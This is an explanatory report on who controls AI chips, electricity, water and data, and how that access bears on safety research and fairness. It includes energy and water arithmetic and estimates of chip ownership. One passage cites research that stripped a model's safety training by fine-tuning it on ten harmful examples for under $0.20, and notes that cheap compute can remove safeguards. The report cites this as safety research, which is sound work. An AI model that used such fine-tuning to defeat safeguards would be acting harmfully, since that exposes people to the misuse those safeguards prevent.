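# Governing access to computing power, energy, water and data for AI safety

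## How chips, electricity, water and data combine in an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised computer chips. The chips need electricity and give off heat that must be removed, often with water, and the models that run on them learn from data. Governing access to these inputs means deciding who gets them, on what terms, and who goes first when there is not enough for everyone. These decisions matter to AI companies and to safety researchers, who need the same machines for experiments on how to find, measure or reduce the harm that AI systems may do. People in the field call the computing power used to develop or run AI "compute", and measure it in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations.

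### From the chip to the data centre

Most of the work in an AI model is multiplication. A model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called parameters. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies them by the numbers that represent the input, using large grids called matrices. An ordinary processor (CPU) does this slowly because it loads values from memory and stores the result for each calculation, and accessing memory takes longer than calculating, according to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*. A graphics processing unit (GPU) contains thousands of arithmetic units that work at the same time, so it can do roughly ten times as much work as a CPU in the same time on a typical training job. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) trades flexibility for more speed. Its arithmetic units sit in a grid and pass each result directly to the next unit without returning it to memory. This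 design suits matrix calculations but little else, and a TPU cannot run ordinary software such as a word processor. GPUs, TPUs and Amazon's Trainium processors are all AI chips.

These chips are used for training and inference. Training produces a model by running huge datasets through it and adjusting its parameters until its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model, for a customer or for a researcher's experiment. Training is often the most compute-intensive part of building a model, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote for Congress. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, found that final training runs took a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Experiments to find out which ideas work are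 a large part of the rest.

One chip is far too slow to train a large model. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 on a 2024 iPad Pro would take several hundred thousand years. Developers therefore split the job across many thousands of chips. These chips must exchange results constantly, so engineers pack them close together to keep the exchanges fast. A standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, while racks in data centres that do no AI work commonly draw about 10. A data centre is the building, or group of buildings, that supplies racks with power, network links and cooling.

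Because chips differ so much in speed, a bare count of them means little. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases on Nvidia's H100 GPU and its peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

One GPU in Nvidia's later GB200 system counts as 2.53 H100e, and one Amazon Trainium2 as about 0.66. These figures are based on theoretical speeds. Real workloads run slower, by varying amounts, because a chip does no arithmetic while it waits for data.

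### Measuring electricity and water

Data centre engineers start from IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment draws at full load, which is well above what the chips draw alone. Epoch AI calculates that the servers in a GB200 system need 1.53 times the power of their GPUs, because they also hold CPUs, memory and network hardware, and that switches and management machines elsewhere in the hall add another 14%. For the older H100, each GPU's share of its server's power is 1,275 watts, or about 1,450 watts of IT power with the same 14% added.

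Then the building itself needs electricity for cooling and lighting, and loses some in its power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead. ISO/IEC (2016), the international standards bodies, define it as a ratio of energy over the same period:

PUE = total electricity of the data centre ÷ electricity of the IT equipment

A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. Google averaged 1.09 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes 1.2 at hyperscalers (companies with very large fleets of data centres, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 elsewhere. These values are for the moment of highest demand and are somewhat higher than a yearly average.

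Water needs more care with words. Withdrawal is all the water that someone takes from a source. Consumption is the part that evaporates or otherwise does not return. The gap between them is unusually small at data centres: Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, estimate that US data centres evaporate about 75% of what they withdraw, against roughly 12% consumed by other users of public water. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) relates water to computing:

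WUE = litres of water used on site ÷ kilowatt-hours of the IT equipment

The ISO standard for water usage effectiveness (WUE) refers to water consumption but allows two categories of measurement. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, points out that one counts all the water that enters the site, while the other subtracts water that leaves for certain kinds of reuse, so two published figures may not be comparable. WUE also divides water by the electricity the servers use. Brand and To (2026), in *In Hot Water*, note that an operator whose servers use more electricity therefore gets a better WUE without saving any water.

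### Why saving water can cost electricity

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. In a modern AI data centre, liquid flows through metal plates on the chips, picks up the heat and carries it to a heat exchanger, where a second loop of liquid moves it towards the outside of the building. Many sites also add a chiller along the way, in effect a large refrigerator, which uses a lot of power.

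Operators release the heat outdoors in two main ways. In an evaporative cooling tower, warm water is sprayed down through rising air, and some of it evaporates, carrying heat away. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so operators regularly drain some of it and top up the tower. A dry cooler uses fans to blow outside air across sealed pipes, without evaporating any water.

"Closed-loop" cooling means only that a fixed quantity of liquid circulates in a given loop, and the cooling system as a whole often still consumes water. A data centre can have a closed loop at its chips and an evaporative tower on its roof, which is why Masanet insists that closed-loop does not mean zero water. Filling the sealed chilled-water loop of a site with 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power takes only about 0.5 to 1.5 million litres, or what three to eight American homes use indoors in a year. The large volumes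 go to the outdoor equipment. Han and colleagues describe a data centre under construction in Indiana that has secured about 30 million litres a day for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather, even though its owner advertises a closed loop that recirculates the same water.

Evaporation removes heat using little electricity. Without it, the outside air has to be cooler than the liquid in the pipes, and on a hot day the operator must run the fans much harder or switch on the chillers. In disclosures collected by Han and colleagues, technology companies report electricity savings of 25 to 35% from evaporative cooling, especially in summer. Over a whole year the difference is smaller. In Nevada, one company's mostly non-evaporative data centre had a PUE 6.4 to 10.2% higher than that of its heavily evaporative one. The summer saving still matters because it comes on the days when the electricity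 grid is under most strain.

New liquid-cooled equipment may ease the trade-off between saving water and saving electricity. Its chips tolerate warm coolant, and the warmer the coolant, the more often outside air alone can cool it. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, simulated this for 57 cities across the world's climate zones. Dry coolers could work without chillers almost all year in every zone if coolant entered the racks at 49 °C, while evaporative systems could do so at 33 °C. Across all the climates and coolant temperatures in the model, dry cooling had the lower PUE in about three-quarters of cases. However, many of those cases assume warmer coolant than is used now, and at 30 °C, a common setting, evaporative systems still saved somewhat more cooling energy. Warmer chips also leak more current and draw more power, and because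 that power counts as IT electricity, PUE can improve while total electricity use rises. The trade-off therefore still applies to many existing data centres, but designers who can use warm coolant may avoid most of it.

### A worked example: 100 MW of IT power

This example uses a data centre with 100 MW of IT power, filled with H100s and running at full load all year. It assumes a PUE of 1.2 and a WUE of 1 litre per kilowatt-hour, chosen for easy arithmetic within the range that operators report.

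- Chips: 100,000,000 W ÷ 1,450 W ≈ 69,000 H100s
- IT electricity: 100 MW × 8,760 hours = 876 million kWh
- Total electricity: 876 million kWh × 1.2 ≈ 1.05 billion kWh, or 1.05 terawatt-hours (TWh)
- Water on site: 876 million kWh × 1 litre = 876 million litres

The electricity is about a ninth of what the city of Seattle uses in a year. The results below come from changing one assumption at a time.

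| Assumption changed | Electricity per year | Water on site per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 TWh | 876 million litres |
| PUE 1.09 (Google's 2025 average) | 0.95 TWh | 876 million litres |
| PUE 1.4 | 1.23 TWh | 876 million litres |
| WUE 0.06 (lowest of 12 US operators in 2024, Han and colleagues) | 1.05 TWh | 53 million litres |
| WUE 1.36 (highest of the 12) | 1.05 TWh | 1,191 million litres |
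| WUE 2.63 (hottest, driest conditions modelled, Zhang and colleagues) | 1.05 TWh | 2,304 million litres |
| Average load 70% | 0.74 TWh | 613 million litres |

The water estimate is much less certain than the electricity estimate. Plausible PUE values change the electricity estimate by about a quarter, whereas reported WUE values differ more than twentyfold. The last row is probably the most realistic correction, since Epoch AI puts average draw at 60 to 80% of capacity. The choice of chip changes neither the electricity nor the water column, but it does change the computing power. With GB200 GPUs, at 2,090 watts each, the same 100 MW building holds only about 48,000 chips, but they amount to 121,000 H100e instead of 69,000.

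In practice the two ratios move together, because both depend on the cooling system. Suppose the owner switches to dry cooling and PUE rises by the percentages from Nevada. The site then saves up to 876 million litres a year and draws an extra 67 to 107 million kWh. Power stations use water too, so part of the saving reappears elsewhere. Masanet gives the sum:

total water = IT electricity × WUE + IT electricity × PUE × water per kWh generated

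Published figures for the water consumed in generating electricity range from zero to just under 5 litres per kWh, excluding hydropower, for which accounting methods differ widely. Assuming 2 litres per kWh, the power stations supplying the original design consume 2.1 billion litres, more than twice the amount consumed on site. Dry cooling needs extra electricity, which adds between 130 and 215 million litres to the power stations' consumption. It still reduces total water consumption, but it increases water use near the power stations and demand on the grid.

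Yearly totals also don't show peak daily water use. The example averages 2.4 million litres a day. Han and colleagues estimate that a utility generally has to reserve between 1.9 and 9.5 million litres a day for 100 MW of evaporative cooling, and more in hot climates.

### Rival inputs, data, and the points of decision

Economists call a good rival when one party's use of it leaves less for others. Chips, power and water are all rival. An hour on a chip (a GPU-hour, the unit in which researchers usually receive computing time) can be used only once. When Anthropic rents chips from Google, Epoch AI subtracts them from what Google's own laboratory, Google DeepMind, has available. Water that a user returns can serve someone downstream, but water that evaporates cannot. Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* that a new data centre in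 a river basin reallocates a finite supply that farms, forests and households already share. Reserving a resource can also exclude others. A water utility that has promised capacity to one customer may have to refuse the next, even if much of that capacity is unused.

Unlike chips, electricity and water, data can be copied without taking anything away from whoever had it first, so a thousand laboratories can train on the same text. When data is scarce, it is usually because a law forbids sharing it, a contract limits its use, or the holder keeps it secret. Developers can get round some of these limits by generating synthetic data with AI models, but this uses chip-hours, and USCC warns that repeated training on such data may make models worse.

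Access therefore depends on a series of separate decisions. A chip manufacturer chooses its customers, and a government may forbid the export. The next decision is the cloud contract. Even the best-known developers depend on one, since cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Researchers who cannot afford such a contract apply for grants of computing time, which a funder or company awards. Data holders grant or refuse licences. A data centre also needs a utility or grid operator to approve its electricity connection, and a permit or supply agreement for its water. In the United States, access to water is mostly decided locally, since municipal systems supply 97% of data centres' water, according to the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers*.

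A refusal at one of these points can shift demand to another. After a severe drought and public protest in Uruguay, Google redesigned a planned data centre to use air cooling instead of evaporation. Approval can also come years before supply. Akinade and colleagues report that the city of Lebanon needs about six years of construction before it can deliver the full water allocation to Meta's closed-loop campus in Indiana.

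## Why access to these inputs matters for safety and for fairness

People who work on AI policy focus more on decisions about chips than on any others along this chain. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why. The paper, written by nineteen people from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and other institutions, argues that compute gives a government more control over AI than data, algorithms or skilled people do.

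### The case for governing AI through compute

The argument depends on compute mattering to what AI can do. Developers increased the compute used to train notable models about 350-million-fold in thirteen years, and the models improved fairly predictably as it grew. Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other inputs.

Large amounts of compute are detectable. A leading training cluster holds tens of thousands of chips, draws tens of megawatts and fills a building that needs permits. An owner could put a cluster underground, but it is hard to hide one entirely. An observer who finds the building still doesn't know what the chips inside are doing. Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. Nobody can stop others from using a published algorithm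 in this way. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

Compute can also be measured, because chips have known speeds and an inspector can count them, whereas there is no good unit for a research team's talent. The supply chain is concentrated, with one company making the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and a few others dominating chip design and the machines that print the circuits. A rule that binds those few firms affects nearly every advanced AI chip.

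Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties allow compute to serve three purposes. The first is visibility. A government could require cloud companies to report large training runs and so learn who is building what. The second is enforcement, for example through hardware that limits how many chips an owner can link together. The third is allocation, which means influencing who builds which AI systems, and when. A government might subsidise compute for uses it thinks beneficial, spread it across more countries, or try to change the overall pace of progress. The authors disagree among themselves about which of these policies would be desirable.

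An allocation decision changes who gets to use chips. It is easy to confuse with a compute threshold, which many AI laws use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer then has extra duties, but the rule does not reallocate any chips. The number of operations is only a rough sign of how capable, and so how risky, a model may be.

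### The safety argument and its premises

The claim that allocation affects safety rests on three premises:

1. Testing AI systems from outside, and research on making them safer, require compute, access to models, and data.
2. Whoever holds these resources largely decides what researchers can study.
3. The holders are often the companies whose systems need studying.

If all three are true, the distribution of these resources affects how well anyone can find the risks of AI. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, makes a similar point in terms of rights. He is concerned with whether universities and public-interest researchers can still test companies' claims without depending on those companies. He does not think this concern gives researchers a right to unlimited computing.

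There is good evidence that companies hold most of the resources. A handful of them own most of the world's AI chips and also build the models. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, while Epoch AI identified none from academia. The main exception is open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter them. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found that Meta's open-weight Llama models were the ones researchers used most. Researchers can study open-weight models without asking the developer for access each time, whereas studying a closed model requires the developer's permission.

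The premise that holders decide what gets studied is harder to establish. Marciniak describes several ways it could happen. A company's terms of service can define which research it permits, a provider can suspend an account, and researchers who rely on free cloud time may shift towards topics that suit the provider's platform. These are plausible, but he does not measure how often they happen. There is better evidence that compute affects who does research. Marginal Revolution's *Is AI centralizing research influence?* (2020) quotes work by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, who estimated what would have happened without the sudden rise of deep learning. They concluded that large firms and elite universities had crowded out lower-ranked universities, and that access to compute caused the divide. Still, in the sample that Hao and colleagues collected, about three-quarters of the papers on foundation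 models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT, have senior authors at academic institutions.

Scientific mistakes can take longer to correct when few researchers have enough compute to test them. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from computer vision. Researchers at first credited the success of CLIP, an influential 2021 model that links images to text, to its training objective. About three years passed before more controlled experiments showed that the objective deserved less of the credit. Khandelwal and colleagues think such corrections would come sooner if smaller groups could afford the experiments. Mistaken beliefs about why a safety method works could also last longer if few groups can afford to test them.

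The premise about what safety work requires groups together three resources that different projects need in very different proportions. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2024), who undid a model's safety training by fine-tuning it (training it a little further) on as few as ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. This important safety finding took almost no compute, but it did require OpenAI to let customers fine-tune its model. By contrast, a team studying how a harmful tendency first develops during training may need no company's permission, but it has to train models itself, perhaps many times.

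### How far compute limits research

The most often quoted figures on academic computing come from a survey by Khandelwal and colleagues. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing clusters at 3 out of 5 or lower, and some complained of waiting two or three days for a GPU. But the survey was small. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions, recruited through Twitter and academic Slack channels, answered over three weeks in April 2024, and people frustrated by a lack of chips may have been more inclined to reply. The lack of cloud budgets is also less serious than it sounds, because universities had good reason to own their hardware. A machine with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

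The same study then timed the training of Pythia, a family of small open language models, on different sets of such GPUs and searched for the fastest settings. The table gives the number of days needed to train each model once from scratch.

| Model size (parameters) | 4 RTX 3090s (desktop GPUs) | 4 A100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 15 |
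| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 32 |

Careful engineering cuts the time needed to train the 1-billion-parameter model on four A100s from 41 days with ordinary settings to 18. Even so, the largest model a researcher can train with four A100s in a few weeks is somewhere above a billion parameters. Controlled experiments take longer because they need several runs. Comparing five versions of the 2.8-billion-parameter model would take almost a year.

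These measurements show that some experiments are out of reach for many academics, but not that compute is the binding constraint, the shortage that stops a project before any other does. In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, asked researchers about this directly. From a list of about 31,000 people in the United States who had published at leading AI venues or worked in industry, they received 410 complete and 123 partial answers, about two-thirds of them from academics.

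Most respondents considered skilled people more important than compute. Asked about their most significant project, 90% called specialised knowledge, talent or skills very or extremely important to its success, against 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. They rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. Academics reported using about as many GPU-hours as people in industry. But researchers who already used a lot of compute worried most about getting more, and the academics among them worried most of all.

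This is the best evidence against treating compute as the main obstacle, but Gelles and colleagues sent out most of their questionnaires in June 2022, before ChatGPT. Hao and colleagues found that foundation models were the subject of 2% of accepted papers at eight leading conferences in 2022 and 35% in 2024, so heavy users of compute may no longer be a small minority. GPU-hours also don't account for differences in GPU quality, as Gelles and colleagues acknowledge. An A100 does more than four times as many operations per second as the RTX 3090 in the table above. Finally, people adapt their plans to the resources they have. One respondent deliberately chose projects that a lack of resources would not block, and someone who does that will rarely have to reject a project for lack of chips. Still, 76% of respondents had revised a project at least sometimes because they had too little compute.

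Hao and colleagues studied whether more compute leads to more success for published research. They identified 5,889 accepted papers on foundation models from 2022 to 2024 and surveyed 229 first authors. The median paper used four GPUs, while the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. The number of GPUs correlated only modestly with citations, while their total computing speed correlated more strongly. At ICLR, the one conference in the sample that publishes its rejections, rejected papers had used somewhat less compute on average, but the distributions for accepted and rejected papers looked very similar. The underlying records are poor, since only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used. Where the researchers could compare a paper with its first author's own account, 46% of those first authors said they had used more than the paper reported.

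Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*. They measured each paper's computing capability by multiplying the number of GPUs in its largest reported set-up by the peak speed of that type of GPU. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by this measure had 84 to 90% of the reported capability but only 27 to 32% of the citations. After adjusting for topic, venue, team size and other factors, they found that ten times the capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank. Capability explained less than 0.5% of the remaining differences between papers. Chen and colleagues do not claim that compute caused this rise.

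Both studies cover only papers that were written, so they miss experiments that nobody could afford to run. Citations are also a poor measure of safety research's value, since a test that finds a dangerous flaw in one widely used product may be worth doing even if few academics cite it.

None of the four studies was designed to measure safety research, so applying their findings to it requires some inference. Much safety research seems feasible on ordinary academic hardware. Most respondents to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey used their GPUs to fine-tune or run models, and 57% used them to analyse how models behave. Safety researchers do all of these things with open-weight models. Compute is a barrier for researchers who need to train models of a realistic size from scratch, or to experiment on models too large for a university's machines.

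Testers of the newest closed models need permission, a budget for queries and enough information to interpret the results. Giving them chips would do little to help, because the developer runs the model on its own hardware. Chen and colleagues think the resource divide in their field is already shifting from owning GPUs to having access to models and interfaces.

Answers to the CSET survey also suggest that providing chips alone could widen the gaps between researchers. Gelles and colleagues warn that the researchers who already use the most compute are best able to use more. A small safety group without an engineer who can run a cluster may get little out of a large grant of GPU-hours. Allocation still affects how well researchers find risks, but the resource that matters most depends on the risk.

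### Three claims about fairness

Even if allocation made no difference to safety, people could object to it as unfair. They may mean at least three things by "unfair", and each needs a different remedy.

One claim is that everyone should get a fair share of AI's benefits. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, argue that this matters more as AI systems become agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Someone with many capable agents can delegate far more work than someone with none, and the agents of different people may compete directly with each other. They think unequal access could therefore give some people lasting power over others. The claim to a fair share mainly supports cheap and reliable access to AI services. It does not show that every country needs its own chips, since a clinic can use a model that runs on another continent. Gomes replies that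 a country that only rents a finished model still cannot train one, or align one with its own languages and institutions.

Researchers have a narrower complaint about unequal access to GPUs. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, a respondent in Oman had trouble finding any GPUs, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 H100s. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four desktop GPUs and no cluster.

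People may also claim a say in how AI is governed, which they could lack even if they enjoyed all its benefits. Marciniak argues that a company exercises "private governance" when its contracts and technical choices set terms for others who can hardly negotiate. He sees the greatest danger when people need the service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions, and cannot get those decisions properly reviewed. This test has the advantage of not treating size as wrong in itself, so a large cloud company with real competitors and a working appeals process would pass.

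In *Governing artificial intelligence for planetary health*, Creutzig, Denton and colleagues (2026) argue that the world should govern AI as a global commons. They sort its risks into social, planetary and safety risks, and stress that these reinforce each other. Because data, energy and compute matter for all three kinds of risk, they propose regulating AI along those dimensions. Their conclusions include limits on AI agents and attention to equity between countries.

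Economists usually keep the word "commons" for resources that are rival but hard to keep people away from, such as a fishery in the open sea. River basins and the atmosphere fit this definition much better than chips do. Chips are rival, but it is easy to keep people away from them, which is why Sastry and colleagues class compute as close to a private good. The proposal of Creutzig and colleagues is best understood as a claim about who ought to have authority over AI, and it needs an argument about justice to support it. The physical nature of chips does not provide that argument and, if anything, explains why a few owners can keep control for as long as the law lets them.

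The remaining claim is that people near a data centre may face higher electricity bills, a strained water supply or polluted air, while its customers live all over the world. Marciniak gives examples from several countries. In parts of London, data centres compete with new housing for scarce grid capacity, and developers have had to wait. Ohio introduced special tariffs so that data centres would bear more of the financial risk of the infrastructure they need. In Chile, an environmental court required the assessment of a data centre project in Cerrillos, Santiago, to include the effects of climate change. *Information is physical* adds that companies are building many new data centres in regions already short of water, and criticises governments for relying largely on voluntary disclosure. The remedies here are tariffs, disclosure rules, compensation and better choices of site, because giving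 residents computing time would not relieve problems such as water shortages.

These claims can conflict. A government that builds a large data centre in a poor, dry region may give its people a larger share of the benefits and more say over the technology, while placing a heavy burden on those who live next to it.

### Objections to widening access

Any scheme that widens access to compute could also spread dangerous capabilities to people who want to do harm. The few GPUs a researcher needs to test a model's safeguards are also enough to remove them, and Sastry and colleagues warn that some specialised models may be dangerous even though they need little compute.

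Gomes answers that restricting access may move the danger somewhere less visible. His evidence includes a smuggling network that shipped at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in violation of US export controls, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions fail on balance. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of an H100 at roughly $30,000, and at that price $160 million buys about 5,300 chips. Other smugglers have no doubt gone undetected, but this network's known shipments would fill less than a tenth of the 100 MW data centre in the earlier worked example. The survey concerns ordinary office workers, whose behaviour is a poor guide to that of a determined attacker.

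Some forms of access are much riskier than others. A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, but the operator of a shared machine can check who applies for computing time, keep records and cut off users. Gomes lists monitored cloud computing with subsidised access as one way to keep more activity where someone can audit it. He prefers a more ambitious plan, in which chips would produce verifiable records of what they run and an international body would oversee the system, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. That plan would take years and would not cover the chips people already own. For grants of computing time to safety researchers, ordinary screening and logging would probably deal with much of the danger.

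Another objection is that the problem will solve itself as computing gets cheaper and open-weight models improve. Gomes cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Small open-weight models now run on consumer hardware. These changes make it much easier for outside researchers to study finished models of a given ability.

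Falling prices help much less with training or with the most advanced models. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months, while the computing power a dollar could buy took two to two and a half years to double. After two years, a university with a fixed budget can buy at most twice as much compute, but a typical notable training run uses sixteen times as much, so the university has fallen behind by a factor of at least eight. Allen and Taufer give a more recent doubling time of about five months, which makes the gap grow even faster. Falling prices may therefore close the gap for last year's models while it widens for the newest ones, whose risks people understand least. Cheap models also spread risks that someone then needs to study.

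The hardest objection to answer is that any authority that allocates compute gains power over everyone who needs it. A ministry that decides which laboratories get chips could favour its friends or refuse its critics in the name of safety. Sastry and colleagues list this concentration of power, threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets among the main risks of their own proposals. They suggest exempting small-scale computing, using controls only for risks that justify acting in advance, reviewing the rules regularly, and adding legal safeguards.

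Defenders of public allocation can reply that companies already make most decisions about who gets access, and they need not publish their criteria or hear appeals. This supports public allocation only if the public body does better. Marciniak's four conditions apply to a government agency as much as to a cloud provider, so an agency that hands out the only affordable compute in a country without giving reasons or allowing appeals would also fail his test.

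Governments can also give researchers money instead of computing resources, which lets researchers choose what to buy. When Gelles and colleagues asked researchers what they would find useful from the government, 325 chose grant funding and 268 chose computing resources. Some said that officials are bad at predicting what researchers will need. But researchers have to spend grants at market prices, often with the same few cloud companies that the grants were meant to make them less dependent on.

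## Who owns, uses and hosts the world's AI chips

How concentrated AI computing power is depends on whether one counts who owns the chips, who uses them or where they are located. A company may own chips and rent them to a competitor in a country where neither is based. At the end of 2025, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power. The five developers with the most computing power used roughly 40% of the world's total, and estimates of the share located in the United States range from about half to three-quarters. Researchers use different methods to estimate these shares, and people often quote one when they mean another.

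### Ownership

According to Epoch AI, the five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) increased their share of the world's AI computing power from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. Google alone owns the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, about a quarter of the world's total (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). All Chinese companies together own just over 5%, and their share has been falling.

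Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI uses revenue and typical prices to estimate how many chips each manufacturer has sold, then divides them among buyers. Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI computing power but does not publish what each customer buys. It does tell investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's capital spending. It estimates that for most of 2025 Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, Meta 13%, and Amazon and Google about 9% each. The chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves are easier to allocate because Epoch AI assigns them to the company that designed them.

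The hyperscalers bought just over half of Nvidia's output but own a larger share of the world's AI chips, and their own designs make up much of the difference. Google's TPUs amount to almost 4 million H100e (90% interval 3.1 to 4.5 million), nearly a fifth of the world's total. Google's lead depends partly on this unit. If TPUs do more useful work than Nvidia's chips at the same rated speed, Google's real share of the total is larger than a quarter, and if they do less, it is smaller.

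Epoch AI also defines "ownership" loosely. It credits a data centre to the technology company behind it even if outside investors own part of it. It generally counts a chip from the moment the manufacturer books the sale, which may be months before anyone switches it on. Hyperscalers and Chinese companies account for about three-quarters of the total, and Epoch AI can only partly identify who owns the rest.

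The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling probably doesn't change the figure much. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia. At around $30,000 each, $3 billion buys 100,000 H100s, or half a percent of the world's total. Smugglers would have to bring in roughly ten times as many to double China's share. Foreign rentals are harder to judge because Epoch AI counts those chips as belonging to the cloud company that rents them out.

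Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its 71% estimate because the data were incomplete. There are signs that the hyperscalers' share may stop rising. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to hyperscalers, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs outright during the year. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

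### Use

A list of chip owners is a poor guide to who can train the most capable models, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips and Google owns far more than its AI laboratory uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five frontier developers had available for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main evidence |
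|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips, times an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A rival's estimate of 1.4 gigawatts |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips, times an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Capacity of its known data centres |

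The estimate for OpenAI is fairly solid. Epoch AI converted the company's published power capacity into a number of chips, using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives a similar figure of 1.64 million H100e.

Anthropic's figure starts from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which is not a neutral source because the two companies compete. The memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI thinks cheaper chips and a late burst of growth could explain the gap.

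For Google DeepMind the arithmetic is simple, but one of the inputs is largely guesswork:

4.98 million H100e owned by Google × 0.69 already running × 0.46 used by DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million

Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, with a plausible range of 32% to 67%. Meta's chips are also hard to divide by use, because the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users need huge numbers of them too. Epoch AI assigns about half to Meta's AI laboratory but calls the number rough.

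The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Their share of the world's computing power depends on how many chips were running, which nobody knows precisely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, 16 million of these were running, and if it takes six months, 12 million were.

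| World total (H100e) | Delay between sale and use | Share of the five developers | OpenAI and Anthropic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | Two quarters | 51% | 24% |
| 16 million | One quarter | 38% | 18% |
| 20 million | None | 31% | 15% |

The bottom row is the least reliable. Epoch AI's estimates for Google and Meta exclude chips that were not yet running, about 31% of Google's and 26% of Meta's, but the total they are divided by includes every chip ever sold. If other owners had a similar share of chips not yet running, about 14 to 15 million H100e were running and the five developers used a little over 40% of them. The developers' own figures are also uncertain. The low ends of the five intervals add up to 4.3 million H100e and the high ends to 8.8 million, although the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

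The best-known AI companies probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's list of likely users of the rest includes recommendation systems, smaller model developers, companies running open-weight models, and AI for images, biology and robotics. The remaining capacity was therefore not necessarily idle or available to others.

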